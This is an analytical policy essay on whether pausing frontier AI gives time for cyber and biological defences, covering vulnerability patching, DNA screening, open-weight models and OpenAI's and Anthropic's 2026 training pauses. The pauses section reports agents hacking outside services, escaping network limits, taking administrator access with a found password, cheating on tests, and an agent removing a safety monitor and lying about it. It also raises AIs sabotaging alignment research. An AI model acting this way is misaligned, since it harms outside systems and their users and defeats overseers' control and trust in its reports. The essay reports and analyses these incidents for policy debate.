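In May, Anthropic could also say that many of the reports were recent, since maintainers by convention get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. By November, that no longer explained the shortfall. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later. The true share is somewhat lower, because Anthropic misses some patches and about 1,100 of the early reports had no outside review, so some were probably false alarms.

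Companies that fix their own code are much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview that was already on general sale.

**Installation.** Anthropic does not count installations, and it warns that many users may not have installed the patches it lists. By convention, people who find flaws wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. Many users need longer. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. At that speed, if a developer takes two weeks to release a patch, half the affected machines are still vulnerable ten weeks after the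 flaw was reported.

Outsiders can check only part of this record. Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic responds by publishing a *hash* of each finding, a short code calculated from the text, so that anyone can later confirm that Anthropic did not alter the finding. But outsiders can't check whether the flaw is real until Anthropic publishes the text. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed only 202.

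### When open-weight models caught up

The earliest claim that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos came in June, when SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released within days of Fable 5, detected flaws about as well as Mythos in targeted tests. But detecting flaws is only part of hacking. CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 across all its hacking tests, well below Mythos, and AISI placed it no higher. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, so an attacker would not need to remove them.

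GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate for the first open-weight model to match Mythos. Z.ai published its weights around 28 August, and in October Anthropic said that the model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier by six to seven months in hacking, which suggests that it was still somewhat weaker. Late August is therefore the earliest well-supported date for a match, though a full match may have come later.

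On that estimate, Anthropic had about six months between first using Mythos internally and public arrival. Partners who joined on 7 April had just under five months, and the organisations that joined in June had less than three.

Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April, the maintainers took the full 90 days to patch it, and users then had the customary 45 days to install the patch. The process would end around 20 August, about a week before the release of GLM-5.3. For a flaw that a new partner reported on 2 June, it would end in mid-October, well after the release. Most open-source flaws had not even been patched when Garrity checked the record, close to the release date. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its own dashboard listed only 421 of them as patched.

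The hold accounts for only part of the six months. Z.ai probably needed most of that time to develop GLM-5.3, regardless of what Anthropic was selling. If Z.ai also learned from the outputs of Anthropic's public models, an earlier release of Mythos would have led to an earlier GLM-5.3, though probably by no more than the length of the hold.

A clearer benefit is that attackers could not buy access to Mythos for 15 weeks. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. Marcus mocks the speed of the change and says Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on". The reversal is less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had said in April that it was developing these safeguards. But outsiders had little time to test them before the release.

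Withholding the model for longer would have done little for open-source software without more people to fix it. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, another month would have added about 100 patches. Anthropic's support went mostly to finding flaws, which was already fast. It offered up to $100 million in model use, compared with $4 million for the groups that help maintainers. The model can also help write patches, but somebody who knows the software still has to review them.

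### Which systems were safer in time

The best-protected systems belong to companies that can find bugs, fix them and install the fixes without waiting for anyone else. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. When it fixes its own servers, its customers have nothing to install. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get Mozilla's fixes with little effort. The Glasswing partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, but Anthropic's update gives no total for how many they had fixed.

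Before Anthropic announced Mythos, well-staffed open-source projects had also patched some of the dangerous flaws it found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Others were in the Linux kernel, where Mythos combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

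Another case shows why a patch may not be enough. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to make a fake bank site look legitimate. The maintainers patched the library by 22 May, but many devices contain their own copy, so manufacturers have to build an update and owners have to install it. An old router whose manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting it will stay vulnerable however long Anthropic waits.

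Nobody has published a count of such devices, and Anthropic's figures don't include them. Their owners can disconnect them, replace them or put them behind a better-protected system. Anthropic also recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs, because these help even without a patch. None of this requires Mythos, and much of it could have begun years earlier. A delay gives these owners more time, but they also need money and a reason to act.

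Thousands of smaller projects fall between these extremes, with a maintainer who doesn't have enough time. In November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch, up from 1,499 in May. Withholding the model gave maintainers a private warning about the worst of these flaws, but most of them had no fix ready when GLM-5.3 came out.

### Selected firms, and patches that help attackers

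Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks who benefits when only a handful of companies that already dominate their industry can use the best models. It also raises the possibility that talk of danger hides a shortage of the computing power needed to serve everyone. Anthropic replies that its first partners maintain software that billions of people depend on, so a fix at Apple or in Linux also protects people outside Glasswing.

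That is a good reason to give Microsoft access before a small software company, but it doesn't justify every advantage the partners received. At one partner bank, Mythos helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. That protected the bank and its customer, but banks outside the programme didn't have Mythos. Anthropic made access fairer by adding 150 organisations in June and, on 6 October, opening three levels of access to security professionals who qualify. Access was least fair in the first two months, when the partners' advantage was also most useful.

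A small group is easier to supervise, but Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Restrictions can also block defenders. American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack, and Swift points out that OpenAI had reduced the same kind of refusals in the models that carried out the attack.

A more serious objection is that the patches themselves reveal the flaws they fix. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the code to work out what was wrong, so keeping the report secret for another 45 days does not help much when the source code is public. GLM-5.3 can already do this cheaply for Firefox fixes. Larger batches of patches make the problem worse, because careful organisations test updates before installing them and larger batches take longer to test. One release from the security company Palo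 Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

Leaving a flaw unpatched is safe only while no attacker can find it. Once GLM-5.3 or its successors can find the same flaw, keeping it secret no longer protects anyone, and users who install the patch are better off. Owners who can't install it are worse off from the day the patch reveals the flaw until the day attackers would have found it anyway. If open-weight models are only months behind, that period is short for most flaws, which favours patching. Patching still harms owners of abandoned devices, but a developer can reduce the harm by privately notifying manufacturers and network operators before the fix becomes public.

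### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI said that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Two days later it began to release the model instead of withholding it, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave the full hacking functions only to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak.

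This is close to what Anthropic had been doing since June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai, which held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, with the two American companies, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, who believes no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Two weeks is Anthropic's average for writing one patch for a serious flaw, so few users could have installed one by the time the weights were released.

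A developer loses less revenue by restricting some functions than by withholding the whole model, because it can sell access to the other functions immediately. It can therefore keep the restriction in place for much longer. But the public version is safe only if its refusals hold up against millions of users, some of whom will try hard to get around them. While Anthropic withheld Mythos, it had to control access for only a few dozen organisations.

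Anthropic has since relaxed some of its restrictions. Swift notes that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 block hacking-related requests about 85% less often than those on the company's flagship. In September, Anthropic also let users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Swift takes the change as a sign that keeping people out no longer achieves much. He is probably right about finding flaws. Attackers can use GLM-5.3 for that, so a refusal mainly inconveniences defenders.

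The restriction still matters for Astra's more advanced skills. If open-weight models trail Astra in hacking by the four to seven months that AISI measured in the summer, they will reach its level between January and April 2027. Defenders with early access can use that time to find new flaws, but the maintainers who have to fix them began November with more than 4,000 open reports.

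## Biological defences that take years to build

Protecting a population against a new disease takes far longer than fixing software. A software maintainer can sometimes write a fix within days and send it to users overnight. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei worried that capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. His best case was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

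Biological defenders have one advantage over people who patch software, which is that they can prepare before anyone has built a dangerous model. A government can check DNA orders or stockpile masks without one, whereas many flaws in Linux and Firefox were found only once Mythos existed. Delaying a dangerous model therefore sets biological defenders back little, apart from the loss of any help it would have given them in designing vaccines and drugs.

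### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening in America is largely an honour system. A company that skips the checks has lower costs and may win the order.

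*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the history of screening back to 2002, when scientists first made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s, but companies could choose whether to use it. A federal framework followed in April 2024, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). It required researchers with federal life-science money to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

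The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It is stronger, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological security. Suppliers must use screening systems that a federal agency has verified, check who their customers are, and report flagged orders. Government testers will try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers' screening, whereas the old framework relied on the companies' own word. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's laboratory. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

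The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it applies only to people who take federal research money. A private laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity projects, set goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also say that AI agents and new laboratory methods may already have made many current checks inadequate without updates, and that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped. This defence can therefore weaken while people are still building it. A halt in AI would remove only part of that problem, because laboratory methods would keep improving.

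### Detection, masks, clean air and vaccines

Health authorities can look for new outbreaks in sewage, hospital patients and air travellers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up its national wastewater system in September 2020, more than half a year after COVID-19 began spreading. Most programmes test for known diseases. To detect an unfamiliar one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in each sample and spot which sequences are becoming more common, which is more expensive and requires regular samples from many places. Building that network takes years of steady funding, and an early warning is useful only if people can act on it.

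Masks and respirators work against any airborne disease, including new ones, and can be stored until needed. A stockpile is probably the quickest of these defences to build. Factories could fill one in a year or two if a government placed the orders.

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps also work without anyone knowing which disease is coming. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling infection in buildings in 2023, but owners don't have to follow it unless a public authority adopts it. A school can plug in a portable filter in an afternoon, but re-equipping most of a country's offices, schools and hospitals would take much longer, since owners usually replace ventilation only when they renovate.

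Vaccine developers can't finish their work until the disease appears. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorised a vaccine in December. Most of the world waited until well into 2021 or later for doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut the time between genome and vaccine to 100 days. If it succeeds, people will still depend on masks, clean air and early detection for the first three months, and for longer wherever doses are scarce.

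### What AI added for novices in a laboratory

How urgent this is depends on how much AI helps non-experts. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease. A randomly chosen 77 had access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

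Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the result rules out very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. They pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that estimates an effect for each task using results from the others as well, so that the many results on an easy task help make up for the few successes on a hard one. The model also accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that the success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it. If 20 people in 100 would succeed using the internet alone, about 28 would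 succeed using both the internet and AI.

The 95% interval around the 1.42 estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely, although the model gives about an 86% probability that it helped at least a little. The 1.42 estimate also can't be multiplied by itself for each task in a sequence. For all three core tasks together, the same model estimates that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, also with a wide interval.

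Other results also suggested a modest benefit. People with AI got further through 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants who used AI more did no better on the cell task than those who used it less.

The trial is weak evidence about the risk from the models of late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since. Better users might also have gained more, since 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

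### Where Anthropic's models stand

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use an existing type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. According to the notes, Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

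Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares the two versions. The earlier version covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The later one requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet.

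The difference matters for the company's strongest models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

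In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections, according to its transparency pages. Anthropic applies these safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that a novice with the model could succeed in a laboratory, so its decision doesn't contradict the trial.

Outsiders can't easily check the CB-2 judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic relies mostly on evaluations that need a lot of expert labour, and calls for third parties to run their own evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

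### Months of lag against years of work

For CB-1, a halt at the frontier comes too late to change much, because closed models with these capabilities already exist and followers can catch up with them during a halt.

It isn't clear whether an open-weight model has reached CB-1 yet, since CAISI did not check GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions. If open-weight models caught up in biology as quickly as in hacking, where one roughly matched Mythos Preview six months after Anthropic began to use it, they would have reached CB-1 in late August 2026. The new federal screening policy takes full effect about 13 months after that date. If Congress extended screening to every supplier in the spring of 2027 and officials took a year to write the rules, they would be ready about 19 months after that date. Sentinel Bio's 2030 goals are more than three years after it. Open-weight models may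 take a few months longer to catch up in biology than they did in hacking, but that would not close any of these gaps.

CB-2 is different because, by Anthropic's account, no model has reached it. A halt could still postpone its first arrival, but only until the followers reached it on their own. In the half-speed case of the worked illustration, CB-2 would arrive publicly in month 18 even if the leaders halted for five years. Gaining three years would require the followers to slow to about a seventh of the old frontier speed.

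Screening and ventilation programmes therefore can't get the time they need if only the leading companies hold back, unless the followers depend almost completely on those companies. Otherwise, the release of capable open-weight models also has to slow.

Partial defences still help. Many suppliers already screen, and an extra year would bring the federal policy into full force. Postponing public arrival by a year would be worthwhile even if the rest of the work took until 2030.

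### Testing open models before release

Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether its weights are open or closed and whatever country it comes from. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model acts against its users' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because the ban would restrict legitimate businesses and terrorists are unlikely to be among them.

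A test of an open-weight model has to cover more than its refusals, because users can remove them. Testers would need to train the model further, as an attacker might, and see what it could then do. If it showed a dangerous ability, its developer would have to keep the weights private or build a version without that ability.

One way to do that is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models without texts relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times as large, and a model of that size may be better at working out what its training data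 left out.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes the weaker performance of Opus 5, a closed model, on biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoiding relevant training. Opus 5 still sells as a strong general model, so the commercial cost seems bearable. But Anthropic treats it as CB-1, so avoiding that training did not bring the model clearly below the lower threshold.

Many technology companies defended open weights in a letter in July 2026. In Amodei's summary, they argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Some people also accused Anthropic of wanting to protect its business. The argument about defenders has some force in biology. Fable 5.1's safeguards still block some biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, so a vaccine researcher without access to Mythos 5.1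 may need an open model for those tasks.

Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He denies only that they *necessarily* favour defenders, and says that tests should settle the question. Tests can measure what a model can do, but not how many people would use it for vaccines and how many for weapons, or how fast a health service would react, so no test would resolve all of this disagreement.

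The rule would also have to bind China, whose developers make the leading open-weight models. Amodei thinks this may be possible, because bioterrorism threatens China too. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, proposes common guidelines for the two countries, so that attackers can't just use models from the one with weaker safeguards. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, agrees on the need to cooperate but wants small, limited steps that don't hold back poorer countries.

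Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, doubts that controls will be easy to enforce. Governments never agreed on a way to verify the treaty against biological weapons, and neither laboratories nor computers have the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear inspection possible. An untested open-weight release would at least be easy to notice, because the developer has to publish it. By then a foreign government could only complain, so preventing such a release depends on Beijing's willingness to act beforehand. China's draft approval rules, which would approve open-source technology automatically, don't yet show that willingness.

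### Resilience or nonproliferation

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying mainly on nonproliferation, which means controlling who gets dangerous AI. They think it can delay its spread by at most a few months, because rivals quickly match frontier models. Keeping it up would take ever more intrusive measures, such as licences for each model and restrictions on open weights, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat it. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

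They don't reject every control on AI, and they regard voluntary tests before release as a mild measure that could give defenders useful time. They object more strongly when a government restricts companies over harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the attackers, and bypasses the legislature. Mandatory testing would do the first two, but not the third if Congress passed it as an ordinary law.

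In biology, the nonproliferation and resilience positions are closer than their labels suggest. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. Much like the uranium controls they contrast with AI, these measures are nonproliferation applied to physical goods, which an attacker can't download. Masks and clean air are resilience in the fuller sense, because they protect people even after every control has failed.

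The weak point in this argument is time. If control over AI delays the hazard by only months, resilience measures that take years to build will not be ready when it arrives, and the public will have to rely on whatever is already in place. That is a good reason to start building them now, but also to want a longer delay.

### Whether governments use the time

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they don't think the US government is good at any of these. The record supports their view. Health authorities drew heavily on the national stockpile of N95 respirators in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Rebuilding it was the easiest job on the list, but successive administrations and Congresses failed to do it for more than a decade. By March 2020 the stockpile held about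 12 million respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year.

The US has even cut vaccine funding. In August 2025 its health department announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. The first COVID-19 vaccines authorised in the US used mRNA.

DNA screening should be an easier case, because hardly anyone in the industry seems to oppose it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both parties. She adds that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them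 to sell in the United States.

But Congress has not passed a law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make suppliers screen their orders and customers, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reported. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI is already asking for a combined version early in the next Congress.

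Even agencies with deadlines miss them. A federal standard due to apply from 13 October was to require suppliers to look for DNA with dangerous functions, even if it resembles nothing on a government list. Ram (2026) reported on 2 October in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop synthesizers necessary to meet their 2030 goals, but they know of nobody who works on it full time.

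Operation Warp Speed is the best evidence that biological defences before 2020 lacked money and urgency more than time. With billions of dollars and a pandemic under way, governments and companies developed vaccines in under a year, when it had usually taken many. A delay in AI provides neither money nor urgency, and it could even reduce the urgency if politicians took it to mean that the danger had passed. It would be worth much more if legislators set a budget and a deadline for each defence when they agreed to the delay.

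## The developers' own pauses and what alignment research gained

Governments must find money for respirators and pass laws on DNA screening, but AI developers need neither public money nor new laws to begin *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. They own the models, employ many of the researchers and decide when the next training run begins. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted parts of their work, citing safety.

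### What stopped

Most of the interruptions affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success. It practises in *environments*, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools and sometimes a network connection. According to Fortune (2026), both companies traced part of their trouble to these environments. A model may learn to earn rewards in unintended ways, such as cheating on a test, and if its environment is badly isolated, it can do so on other people's computers.

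| Developer and date (2026) | What stopped | Stated purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Securing training environments, extending monitoring | Resumed in part after two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Setting stricter standards for the run | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Unclear whether it has ended |
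| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety | Shelved |
| Anthropic, after incidents disclosed in July | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Response to agents' unauthorised actions | In-house tests resumed |
| Anthropic, the same period | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Response to agents' unauthorised actions | Most RL resumed after several weeks |
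| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Protecting the weights, improving alignment | Delayed by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said in its announcement that smaller training runs and tests were continuing while the largest run stayed on hold. Eleven days earlier, it had slowed work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, although Astra took no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models for that reason.

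The September pause came after further lapses. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent in a training task found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. It also lists unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

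Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured an outside partner's test environment. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four models reached live systems in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. One of them, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator access to another organisation's system and reached somebody's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

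Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the pauses. They were voluntary, since Anthropic had in February withdrawn its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

### What the companies did, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI says its repairs included isolating untrusted code more strongly, restricting network access, reducing standing access rights and removing shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. New monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the system pauses automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. By September, OpenAI was also writing a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that a run is safe enough,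 before any RL run it expected to make a model much more capable, Altman said in a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

Most of these measures are *containment*, which limits the damage a misbehaving model can do, whereas alignment would make the model less inclined to misbehave. Engineers already know how to cut a computer off from a network, so they can improve containment in two weeks. OpenAI says it also strengthened its alignment training, but that is harder to finish quickly because researchers have to train a model, look for failures and train it again.

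Two weeks was clearly not enough to complete the repairs. OpenAI tightened its network controls in August, but an agent still found a gap in September. In October the company disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The August work may have prevented other escapes, but nobody can count them.

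Outsiders have some independent evidence about the Hugging Face attack, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents behaved. They have much less about the pauses. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it would delay Astra, and customers would notice if a promised model failed to appear, but a training run that doesn't happen leaves no such evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. They also complained that OpenAI makes these decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, though those developers can't see what OpenAI is doing either.

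The evidence for Anthropic's pretraining delay is stronger because the company disclosed it in a share prospectus, and investors can sue an American company over false statements there. The reasons for the delay are less clear. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it wanted to protect the weights and its intellectual property from theft. In his November essay, Amodei gave better alignment as another main reason and said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

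The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* points out that a draft of the prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Investors therefore can't tell whether the six weeks brought more alignment work or only postponed the run.

Toner suggests a better measure than length. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she says pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is. Anthropic's own schedule shows how demanding this could be. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of completing a strong majority of its planned security improvements, including protection of model weights and training, by 1 July 2027. If pretraining starts in January, that will be about six months before the target date. But the most important improvements may come first, and Amodei says he will postpone the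 run again if necessary.

He will be under pressure not to. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and explained that the call was about future models able to fully automate AI research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will accept embedded evaluators but otherwise won't pace alone. The trial of a 14-day waiting period, announced later, goes a little further.

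### How much research fits into a month

Some alignment research has to be done in sequence. A team trains a model, sees how it misbehaves, forms an explanation, changes the training and then tests whether the fix survives further training. Each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so a second team can't run the next one at the same time. Other work, such as reading transcripts, attacking a monitor or trying variations of a fix, can easily be divided among a hundred people or AI agents.

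A simple formula shows the difference. Let *s* be the months of work that must happen in order, *w* the months one team would need for everything else, and *n* the number of teams. The project takes

*T* = *s* + *w*/*n*

months. Suppose *s* is 4 and *w* is 12. Four teams need 7 months, twelve teams need 5, and no number of teams can finish in less than 4. If a dangerous model is due in five months, four teams will be two months late, and the developer can either delay the model by two months or triple the number of teams. If the model is due in three months, only a delay will help.

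Developers have plenty of room to give safety work more resources. In a sample week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. Raising that share to 12% for six weeks would give safety researchers as much extra computing as a six-week delay at the old share, but it would not make the sequential experiments finish sooner.

Experienced people are harder to add. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, as well as Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety or alignment teams there. A company that loses such people during a pause may learn less from it than its length suggests.

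AI systems might supply some of the missing labour. In August 2026, a study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out alignment experiments, reported that the agents mitigated ten failures in models. It compared the agents with 28 human researchers on seven of those failures. This is useful evidence about work that divides easily, since a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. But ten failures is a small sample, and someone has to notice and define a failure before anyone can score an attempt to fix it. The study doesn't show how well agents would find a failure that no one has thought of, or whether their fixes would work on a much stronger model.

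If agents speed up the divisible work, each month of delay becomes more valuable. In the example above, four teams have time to complete one project in a year, but could complete almost three if agents did the divisible part almost instantly. The developer must then be able to trust the agents. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that more capable AIs could sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves, and points out that limiting the models used in research delays the point at which they could do so. Slower progress could therefore prolong the period in which agents are good enough to help but still too weak to deceive the people checking their work.

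### Research that needs the newest models

Some failures don't appear in weak models. A model that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't coordinate an attack with hundreds of copies of itself, so researchers who want to prevent such attacks need to study a model that can. This supports Amodei's argument that a pause makes more sense now than in 2023.

Much other alignment research doesn't need the latest model. Researchers can use older models to develop methods for reading a model's internal calculations, and Kyle O'Brien's team used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3 to study the removal of dangerous training data. Open-weight models are especially useful to people outside the large companies, who can inspect and retrain them without permission. A method that works on an older model still needs testing on the newest, but the testing may take only a small part of the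 project's time.

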